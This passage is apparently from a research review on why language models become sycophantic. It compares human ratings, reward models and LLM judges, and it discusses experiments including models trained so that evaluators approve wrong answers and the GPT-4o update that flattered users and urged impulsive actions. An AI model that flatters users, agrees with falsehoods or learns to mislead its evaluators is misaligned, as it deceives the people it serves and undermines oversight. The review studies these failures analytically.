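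Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied people with a stake of their own. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before deciding, participants said which way they leaned, and some then talked to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. The difference was 59 points for a second version that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

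Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again when that choice could have real consequences, though the evidence for this effect is weaker. The result seems inconsistent with people generally wanting more flattery, but it doesn't show that they dislike the flattery they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best.

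That suggestion reconciles most of the experiments. In the conversations about real conflicts, the sycophantic chatbot that people preferred endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, while the chatbot it was compared with disapproved of them. The ordinary model in the study by Naveed and Fain already sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on a set of survey questions where an unbiased model would average 50%, and making it more sycophantic did not improve its ratings. Approval appears to rise as chatbots go from criticizing users to agreeing with them about as much as today's chatbots do, and to flatten or fall with more agreement than that.

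The overshoot test would give the proxy-failure view more support if ordinary chatbots were well past the peak. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, while the version that people liked less was far more sycophantic than existing models. So the typical model does not seem to have overshot, although particular models may have.

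The peak in people's preference for agreement probably also depends on the task. People making a decision about money have a reason to want information, and in tasks with a correct answer the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A one-sided reply does less harm to someone who wants comfort after a quarrel, at least in the short run. An average curve could therefore look reassuring even if a chatbot trained on it flattered some users too much and others less than they would like.

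### What people say they want

People rarely say that they want to be flattered. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people stated how important various qualities of an AI's responses were to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy at 88.7 on average and helpfulness at 89.6. They rated reflecting their own values lowest, at 54.2.

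When the same people explained why they had chosen a particular response, the importance of values rose to 67.0 and that of accuracy fell to 79.4, shrinking the gap between them from 34 points to 12. But 61% of the conversations were about values or controversial topics by design, and participants could mark a quality as not applicable, which they did for values in 21% of the unguided conversations. Both facts would raise the average for values even if nobody's priorities had changed, so the smaller gap doesn't establish that people reward agreement despite saying they value accuracy.

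People who said they cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that *other* participants had perceived as strong on it. However, their stated priorities did not predict a preference for responses that scored higher on measures computed from the text. Features that participants were not asked about in the survey, such as length, formatting and refusals, were at least as closely related to ratings as those measures were. This suggests that people who say they want accuracy reward answers that seem accurate to them. If agreement makes an answer seem objective, as it did for many participants in the experiments about conflicts, someone who sincerely wants the truth can choose the sycophantic answer for that reason.

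Researchers can partly test whether people would change that vote once they knew better. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot less, thought it less objective and were less inclined to return to it. These effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). The banner did not detectably change how understood they felt or how sure they were of being in the right.

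Part of the approval therefore seems to come from mistaking agreement for objectivity, and a warning reduces that part a little. People still enjoy feeling understood after the warning. But the banner was only a general warning about the chatbot. Participants never learned whether they were wrong about their own conflict, which in most cases nobody could have established. Giving the actual fact to raters judging the Great Wall captions would be a much stronger test of whether they chose the agreeing answer out of ignorance.

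## Whether reward models favor agreement more than people do

Reward models trained on preference data do not clearly favor agreement more than people do, but LLM judges seem to. Comparing them requires people and reward models to choose between the same responses, but many tests of reward models don't include people.

### The same pairs for people and reward models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. For sycophancy, GPT-4o answered a question, then rewrote the answer to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language without overdoing it. It then rewrote that version to remove the agreeable language. People and reward models compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

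Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority decided. Most judges were paid raters in the United States and Britain, but three of the researchers judged vagueness because those questions required expertise. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons.

The reward models' choices differed widely from people's on several features. The models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. But the models chose lists 89.5% of the time, as did people, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs.

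The result for sycophancy is harder to interpret. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often, but the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 40.6% of pairs.

Both results can be true because opposite errors cancel in the overall rate. If most people choose the agreeable version in 50 of 100 pairs and a reward model also chooses it in 50, only 30 pairs may be in both groups. The reward model then disagrees with the majority on 40 pairs, 20 in each direction, even though the rates are equal. In the jargon comparisons, most errors favored jargon. The rates differ by 27 points and the disagreements exceed 50%, so the reward models must have chosen jargon against the majority in at least 38% of pairs.

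Under strong optimization, errors like these can raise sycophancy even when the reward model has no average bias toward agreement. But some of the 40.6% may not be error.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

Three votes are a poor guide to what most people prefer when opinion is nearly even. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among their raters by scoring a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one split as 2/3. The average for sycophancy was 74.1%, excluding 15 pairs with ties or fully split votes. Three raters choosing at random would be unanimous a quarter of the time and would average 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 75%. If they also voted "tie" one time in ten, about 85 of every 100 pairs would have a majority, and the average would be 74%. The votes therefore give no sign that people shared a preference about particular pairs.

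With so few pairs, a weak shared preference could still have gone unnoticed. Suppose a share q of all people would choose the more popular version of each pair. A flawless reward model, which always picks that version, matches the majority of three raters with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). The table shows how often the flawless model would disagree with that majority, and how many pairs a real reward model would have to get wrong for its disagreement rate to reach 40.6%.

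| People who prefer the more popular version (q) | Expected agreement score | Disagreement of a flawless reward model | Pairs a reward model must get wrong to reach 40.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 75.4% | 41% | almost none |
| 60% | 76.0% | 35% | 18% |
| 65% | 77.3% | 28% | 28% |
| 80% | 84.0% | 10% | 38% |

The observed score of 74.1% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it fits the first two rows well, the third barely and the last not at all. Noise could explain all of the disagreement about sycophancy, or the reward models could be wrong about a quarter of the pairs. Noise alone cannot explain the result for vagueness, where the raters' agreement score was 85.7%. By the same formula, a flawless reward model would have differed from those raters on only about 8% of pairs.

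The comparison of these similar rates is also imprecise. With 85 pairs and this much disagreement, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so the test could easily miss a reward model whose rate of favoring agreement is 10 points higher than people's. Still, nothing in the data suggests such a gap, and retraining the reward models to avoid agreeable answers did not bring them closer to the raters' judgments.

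The new raters may also differ from the people whose choices trained the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one response contained jargon, that response was chosen 54.4% of the time. This is closer to the reward models' 47.5% than to the new raters' 20.9%, so the reward models may have accurately learned how to score jargon from comparisons that the new raters would have decided differently. A difference between raters is less of a concern for sycophancy, because the correlation between being agreeable and being chosen was about the same in the Skywork sample as among the new raters.

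A bigger limitation is that the prompts in this experiment expressed opinions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and contained no factual errors. The experiment shows how people and reward models respond to a little validation, but a reward model could match people on that and still differ from them when a user states something false.

### When the user believes something false

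Sharma and colleagues tested false beliefs in 2023, using the reward model behind Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that ostriches bury their heads in the sand, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty according to how probable Claude 2 rated each one. In every prompt the user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. There were three kinds of answer:

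- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right."
- an explained correction, which gave reasons in a paragraph
- a sycophantic answer, which argued persuasively for the misconception

The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence that it favors agreement, because the sycophantic answer was a reasoned paragraph and the correction was a single sentence. People might have made the same choice, but Sharma and colleagues did not ask them to compare these two answers.

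Five crowdworkers judged each pair of a sycophantic answer and an explained correction, without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became more difficult. The reward model also usually scored the correction higher, but on the most difficult misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

The crowdworkers and the reward model were both weakest on similar material. This fits the version of the flawed-approval view in which raters cannot tell that an answer is wrong. The crowdworkers were judging a reply to somebody else and had no stake in the belief, so their mistakes are unlikely to come from a wish to be flattered. But a similar trend does not establish that the reward model learned its errors from people. Persuasive falsehoods about obscure subjects are hard for anyone to judge, and a reward model could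 misjudge them whether or not human raters did.

The design also favored the sycophantic answers. Sharma and colleagues instructed a language model to deceive people subtly, drew 4,096 answers for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections. The best of 4,096 normally distributed scores is about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. If noise accounts for a third of the variance, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, 1.2 of those standard deviations are error. They selected answers with the reward model used to train the deceiving model, and may have tested a different one. To the extent that the two reward models shared errors, the tested one would favor the selected answers more than people would. It could then look more sycophantic than people even if it rated ordinary answers just as well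 as they did.

The 45% figure is also rough because the most difficult level contains only about 33 misconceptions, and some are debatable, such as "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the statements may be true, and call the dataset a proof of concept.

### Reward gaps without human votes

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on a larger set of factual questions. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and compared the average scores from three open reward models. These models had 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons, not AI feedback.

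On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the reward models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with a false claim than to responses that corrected it. A developer who optimized against these models would therefore be rewarding false agreement on those prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

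Reward scores alone cannot show whether the reward model or human approval is at fault, because the same scores are compatible with different human preferences. For example, a reward model might score agreement above correction on 350 of 1,000 prompts. If people shown the same responses preferred agreement on exactly those 350, the model would have the direction right every time, and the fault would lie in human approval. If they preferred correction on all 1,000, the model would be wrong on 350, and the proxy-failure view would be right about those prompts. If they preferred agreement on 350 other prompts, the model would be wrong on 700, even though it favored agreement exactly as often as people did.

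Fein and colleagues also didn't have people vote on the answers in their tests, so their results don't show whether reward models favor agreement more than people do. People would not necessarily have chosen the right answers to factual questions. Crowdworkers in the misconception experiment did not always choose the correction, even when it came with an explanation.

Some of the reward gap may have causes other than agreement. Shapira and colleagues generated one group of responses by telling the model to confirm and justify the user's answer, and the other by telling it to check the facts and say when the user was wrong. They warn that the reward models may have favored the encouraging style of the agreeing responses, and they did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts also had no factual answer, such as one in which the user asked for the model's favorite color and suggested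 blue.

Human votes on these responses would settle much of this, and one vote per pair would be enough to measure an average bias across many pairs. With 2,000 pairs, a researcher could compare the reward model's average predicted probability of a vote for agreement with the share of human votes for agreement. That share would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Finding out which prompts the reward model gets wrong would take far more votes per pair. If people split 60–40 on a pair, a researcher would need about 40 votes for the majority in the sample to match the true majority nine times in ten.

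### Judges that are language models

Bharadwaj and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge their pairs. These LLM judges chose the more agreeable version in about 75% to 85% of the sycophancy pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The difference is far larger than the sampling error and is the best evidence here that a substitute for human judgment can favor agreement more than people do.

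It could still exaggerate how much the judges' tastes differ from people's. If 60% of people preferred the agreeable version in 80 of 100 pairs, and 60% preferred the plainer version in the other 20, a judge that always picked the more popular version would choose agreement 80% of the time. The majority of three raters would choose it in only 0.8 × 0.648 + 0.2 × 0.352 = 59% of pairs, because when a preference is narrow, the majority of a small group often differs from the majority of the population. The observed rate of about 50% is lower still, but with only 85 pairs the difference could be due to chance.

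Even such a perceptive judge would distort training. In this example, the agreeable version gets 56% of individual human votes but 80% of the judge's verdicts. A reward model that learned only these overall rates would give agreement a reward advantage of 0.24 from the human votes and 1.39 from the judge's verdicts. At β = 5, a chatbot that started at 20% agreement would reach 46% in the first case and 99.6% in the second. Training on the judges' verdicts would therefore overstate human approval of agreement, whether the judges favor agreement where people don't or merely report narrow preferences as certain ones.

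These three judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the bias varies between models. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three open models ranked responses according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave. The researchers then predicted each model's rankings from scores on 89 kinds of behavior. A grader scored sycophancy by checking how far a response differed from new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed.

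The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but Gemma 3 12B still favored it when ranking responses. Sycophancy had a weight close to zero in Qwen3 14B's rankings and a negative weight, as intended, in GPT-OSS 20B's. Each model both scored the behaviors and ranked the responses, so the weights may partly reflect how well each model recognizes sycophancy. People did not rank the same responses, so the weights don't show which judge was closest to human approval.

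A judge's instructions can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from 3,602 values that people and AI systems express in conversation and picked 20, including supportiveness and empathy, because they seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. They then had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each value, using a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded sycophancy almost by definition. For example, those for social harmony favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

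For each of 20 values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that emphasized the value and another with a judge that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average and the second in 36.9%. The first copy did so more often in all 20 pairs, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. When the researchers picked 20 values at random instead, the differences went both ways, so a judge asked to reward a pleasant quality does not always reward agreement.

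The wording of the instructions had a modest effect, even though the values were chosen to produce one. Training with a judge that had neutral instructions led to 37.9% inappropriate agreement, only 2 points less than training with the judges that emphasized the values. But the neutral judge may itself have favored agreement, as the judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues did, and comparing sets of instructions cannot detect a bias present under all of them. The gap between the two groups also grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

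## What happens to sycophancy and to human approval as optimization proceeds

Optimizing against a learned reward makes language models more sycophantic in some experiments and less so in others. People often approve of the optimized responses, but their approval can fall sharply when optimization is strong, and it can also rise when the answers have not improved. To tell the two views apart, researchers would need to measure both whether a model agrees more with users who are wrong and whether real people like that same model's responses, but each of the main experiments measured only one.

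### Sycophancy under growing pressure

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues optimized responses against the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They tracked three kinds of sycophancy:

- feedback sycophancy: the model comments more favorably on an argument when the user claims to like it
- answer sycophancy: the model's accuracy changes when the user tentatively suggests or rejects an answer
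- mimicry sycophancy: the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem

Best-of-N sampling used up to 32 responses to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as N grew. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. In a separate run against a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend.

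Mimicry therefore moved in opposite directions under reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, although both used the same reward model. The two methods began from different language models and used different prompts, which may fully explain the difference. It may also arise because reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas best-of-N only chooses among responses to a single prompt. If most users in the training prompts are right, reinforcement learning could teach the model a general habit of agreeing with them, which could carry over to prompts where the reward model would have scored a correction higher. Neither reward-model error nor flawed human approval would explain this well, because sycophancy would rise on prompts where neither the raters nor the reward model favored it. Sharma and colleagues did not test for such a habit, though they note that the effects of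 reinforcement learning depend on the mix of prompts.

They also tried the same reward model with a short exchange placed before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful responses and the assistant promised to give them. Best-of-N sampling with this version consistently chose less sycophantic responses. The reward model could evidently detect sycophancy, but gave it less weight when the user hadn't asked for the truth. That lower weight may accurately reflect how much ordinary users care about truth, or it may be too low.

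In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses to each of the 266 misconceptions and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This reduced sycophancy overall, but on the most difficult misconceptions about 75% of the selected responses were still sycophantic. An oracle that always preferred a truthful response would have left about 25%. The oracle fails only when none of the responses is truthful, so on roughly half of these misconceptions the reward model chose a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

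The 75% figure may reflect how rare truthful responses were as much as how the reward model scored them, so it does not mean the model scored sycophantic responses higher on average. Suppose 1% of the responses were truthful, or about 41 against 4,055 sycophantic ones. If all the scores came from the same normal distribution, the best of the 4,055 would typically be 3.6 standard deviations above average and the best of the 41 only 2.2. Truthful responses would need to score about 1.4 standard deviations higher on average for the top-scoring response to be truthful half the time.

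### The reward gap and the starting rate

In the best-of-N experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the sign of the reward gap predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell. The prediction could have failed, even though the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. The researchers measured the gap on responses that other language models had written under instructions to agree or to correct, then ran best-of-N on ordinary responses from a separate model. The gap is also an average, while best-of-N depends on the top scores.

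They also examined a public version of that separate model trained with reinforcement learning. It was more sycophantic than the original over the whole set of prompts, even though the reward models they tested favored agreement on only 30% to 40% of prompts. This can happen if the original model rarely agreed. Suppose the reward favors agreement on 35% of prompts, and optimization is so strong that the model always agrees on those and never on the rest. It would then agree 35% of the time, which is an increase if it started at 20% and a decrease if it started at 60%.

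Selection reduced sycophancy in the misconception test partly because the model had been instructed to be sycophantic, so its starting rate had little room to rise. A fall in sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is sound, and a rise is weak evidence that people like flattery. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues asked people to rate the optimized responses, so these experiments can't show whether approval rose or fell along with sycophancy.

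### Summaries that people stopped liking

Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people when they traced how the true score rises and then falls. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had already seen a similar rise and fall with real raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (roughly 35 words), using RLHF with comparisons by paid labelers.

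Moderate optimization against a reward model worked very well. In 61% of comparisons, labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the people who wrote the posts. For a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate such human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. But when Stiennon and colleagues continued to optimize against a fixed reward model, labelers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

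An accurate reward model could not have produced this fall, so it is the clearest case of proxy failure measured with human ratings. It also shows why developers use a KL penalty to limit how far a model may move from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model from producing outputs too different from those the reward model saw in training.

The labelers were in a good position to notice the decline because they only had to check a one- or two-sentence summary against a short post. Stiennon and colleagues had also given them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their judgments. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Human approval was thus close to the intended target, and the main remaining source of error was the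 reward model.

In an earlier project on the same task, the problem was human approval itself. Stiennon and colleagues report that the project's labelers rarely agreed with the researchers and liked summaries that copied sentences from the post. The resulting model wrote summaries that the labelers considered good and the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues closed much of this gap by working closely with their own labelers, and reward-model error then became visible under strong optimization. Much the same method can therefore fail through flawed approval or through reward-model error, depending on how well the raters judge.

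We can learn little from summaries about when people would tire of flattery, because summarizing a text doesn't involve agreeing with a user. Human approval also fell only under more optimization pressure than a careful developer would apply. The typical chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann examined did not seem to have been optimized so far that users liked it less, so most sycophancy probably doesn't arise from a collapse in approval.

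### Wrong answers that people came to accept

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, approval rose but the answers hardly became more correct. They used models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Another wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known right answers, so they could measure correctness separately from approval.

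They trained the question-answering model with either a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments or one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. This imitated the human evaluators, who usually wrote two or three tests of their own.

Afterwards, 35 evaluators judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after training. Wen and colleagues had used a trial round to dismiss candidates who judged carelessly or agreed blindly with the model.

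| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the setting where evaluators judged similar arguments, they ended up doing worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after training, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people.

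These figures also show which outputs gained approval. Approval counts right and wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, while the error rate counts wrong outputs they accepted and right ones they rejected. If correctness stays the same, the change in wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, as a share of all outputs, is therefore

(change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

and the change in right outputs they accepted is half the difference. For the model trained on judgments of similar arguments, accepted wrong answers increased by (6.0 + 15.6)/2 = 10.8 points, while accepted right answers fell by 4.8. For the Chatbot Arena reward, the changes were +8.4 and +1.0. For programs, they were about +14 and zero. Almost all of the additional approval in these experiments went to wrong outputs.

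### Goodhart's law one level up

The failure here was mainly a mismatch between human approval and the intended target. Training raised the learned reward, and approval rose with it, so the reward did capture something evaluators liked, but correctness did not rise. The clearest evidence is from the program task, where the evaluators' verdicts across programs had a correlation of 0.59 with the two simple tests and only 0.49 with correctness. Optimizing for the simple tests was therefore a better way to win approval than writing correct programs.

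This is also a case of Goodhart's law, because approval became a less reliable measure. When evaluators judged similar arguments, their verdicts were right 57% of the time before the model's training and 42% afterwards. They had relied on signs that usually accompany errors, such as an argument that contradicts itself or a program that crashes on an unusual input. Training removed many of these signs but left the errors in place. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator tried. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. Its code was also harder to follow, so the evaluator had to rely on those tests.

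When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, evaluators were misled far less and correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. A developer who chose the model with the larger gain in approval would have picked the one whose correctness barely improved. Reading a few examples might not have revealed the problem, because the developer could be misled as the evaluators were. An automatic check, a probe of a model's internal activity, did little better than chance at identifying faulty programs here, although it identified them almost perfectly when another model had been deliberately trained to write them.

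The reward model may still be partly at fault in the question task. It was trained on judgments of similar arguments from people who had no time limit, while the evaluators had three minutes for a passage of roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need several times as long to read. If people with unlimited time would have rejected more of the new arguments, then the reward model predicted its raters' judgments incorrectly, and approval rose only because the evaluators were hurried. This objection applies less to the program task, because Wen and colleagues modeled its reward on the evaluators' own habits.

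The larger limitation is that the models defended their own mistakes rather than endorsing a user's. The experiments provide no evidence about raters who recognize flattery and enjoy it, or who want to hear that they were right in a quarrel.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy and user approval appear to have risen together in ChatGPT. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and four days later it started to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

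The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable responses.

Small changes can easily add up in this way, because strong optimization turns a narrow advantage into a habit. Suppose the overall reward favors correction by 0.4, and each of three changes moves it 0.15 toward agreement. Any one of them leaves an advantage of 0.25 for correction, so at β = 20 a model that starts at 20% agreement ends up almost never agreeing. All three together produce an advantage of 0.05 for agreement, and the same model ends at 40%. Separate tests of the changes would all have looked reassuring.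 (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.)

Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their checklist, and no other pre-release test measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

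This appears to support the flawed-approval view. Real users gave the ratings, training on those ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, and other users liked the result. Experts who judged the model by OpenAI's written standards for its behavior were more doubtful. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This explanation attributes the problem to ratings collected too early rather than to a reward model that predicted them inaccurately.

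The case is less conclusive than it looks. Users in the test judged the whole update, so they may have liked its better memory or fresher information and tolerated the flattery. Thumbs ratings come only from people who choose to click, and OpenAI does not say how accurately its reward captured them. The public objections after the release may have come from different people, so they don't show that the test users had changed their minds. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have needed to test versions that differed only in sycophancy and ask the same users again some weeks later.

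### Sycophancy before preference training

Both views assume that sycophancy comes mainly from optimizing a reward learned from people's preferences. Yang and colleagues challenge that assumption. They use three benchmarks to measure sycophancy after every stage of training in three small models with public training recipes. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a right answer when the user pushes back. The opinion benchmark measures how often it sides with the user's stated view, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT, which covers social sycophancy, measures how often it validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

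| Benchmark | Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
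| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised four of the nine scores, left one unchanged and lowered four, for an average change of +0.3 points. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues similarly found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning. They added that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalized it.

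The models differ more than the small average suggests. Preference training raised all three scores for OLMo 3, but only the opinion score for Tülu 3. SycEval also measures how often models accept valid corrections, which helps distinguish sycophancy from a general tendency to change answers. After SFT, Tülu 3 gave in to 50.9% of false challenges and accepted 70.0% of valid ones. Preference training improved both figures, to 45.1% and 78.5%. In OLMo 3 it made both worse, from 60.5% to 63.8% for false challenges and from 76.4% to 71.2% for valid ones. Preference training can therefore make a model better or worse at telling valid challenges from false ones, roughly as one would expect from the sign of the reward gap.

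OLMo 3's largest increase in opinion score after SFT, 11.7 points, came during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. It is not obvious why such a reward would favor agreement with a user's politics. The released data for that stage include prompts and rewards but no responses, so Yang and colleagues could not analyze what the model had learned from.

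### Approval at second hand

Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy may come more from developers' choices of training data than from human preferences. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly the training examples activated it. On average, supervised fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples did, and they were between 7 and 43 times as numerous.

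This part of the evidence is weak because the measure seems to pick up cheerful wording as well as sycophancy. A typical example from Tülu 3's highest-scoring dataset is an arithmetic problem about a man taking his three children to a swimming pool. Counting examples is also a poor way to judge their effect, because preference training uses the difference between two responses. In all three models, the preferred responses scored higher on this measure than the rejected ones, so the preference data did push slightly toward whatever the measure detects.

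The stage-by-stage scores are more convincing, but they don't show where the sycophancy in the SFT data came from. Leading commercial models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote a sizable share of that data. OpenAI likewise describes SFT on ideal responses from people "or existing models". A model trained to imitate a sycophantic model's responses can become sycophantic without being trained on a reward itself.

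Suppose preference training raises a teacher model's agreement rate from 20% to 65% because its raters favor agreement 60–40 and β is 5. A student trained to copy the teacher's responses will also agree about 65% of the time. If the student's own raters then favor correction 52–48, preference training at β = 5 lowers its agreement rate to 56%. Anyone who measured only the student would see sycophancy appear during SFT and decline during preference training, even though the teacher's raters caused the increase by favoring agreement.

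Indirect human approval cannot easily explain everything in the table. On the opinion benchmark, the three models sided with the user about 72% of the time before SFT. That is 22 points above the neutral 50%, roughly half of their final excess. They may have learned from ordinary text that people tend to give answers that match the views around them. The high SycEval scores before SFT are harder to interpret. OLMo 3 accepted 78.4% of false challenges at that point but only 65.7% of valid ones, which looks more like a failure to keep a correct answer, a skill it had not yet learned, than an attempt to please. SmolLM3's opinion score jumped to 96.1% during an intermediate stage of training on reasoning examples, before SFT began.

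Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace how preference training influenced the models that wrote the SFT data. As a preliminary check, they scored a public collection of human preferences from Stanford and found that it activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT or the preference data did. But as far as is publicly known, the commercial models were not trained on that collection, and the measure has the weakness described earlier.

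A better test would compare one teacher model before and after its preference training. Researchers could have both versions answer the same prompts, then train two copies of a base model, each on one version's answers. If only the copy trained on the later answers became sycophantic, the cause would be the teacher's preference training, even though the copy had not been trained on preference data itself. The researchers would still need to ask the teacher's raters what they preferred, in order to find out whether its reward model had predicted their preferences correctly.

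## Remedies that make the reward model more accurate

A more accurate reward model reduces sycophancy only if the old one overrated agreement. If people do prefer answers that agree with them, predicting their choices better will leave the chatbot as sycophantic as before or make it more so.

### More comparisons and larger reward models

A reward model trained on too few comparisons may learn which answer people prefer but underestimate how strongly they prefer it. Fixing this error can reduce sycophancy or increase it, depending on which answer they prefer. Suppose raters split 60–40, the reward model predicts 52–48, and a chatbot initially agrees with the user 20% of the time. At β = 5, training changes that rate to 14% if the raters favor correction and to 27% if they favor agreement. If the reward model instead predicts the true split, the rates after training are 3% and 65%, respectively.

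Wang and colleagues distinguish reducible from irreducible error. More data and larger models reduce the error that comes from limited data, but they do not correct biases in the data, such as annotators' unintended liking for flattery. Wang and colleagues warn that more data may even worsen the effects of such biases.

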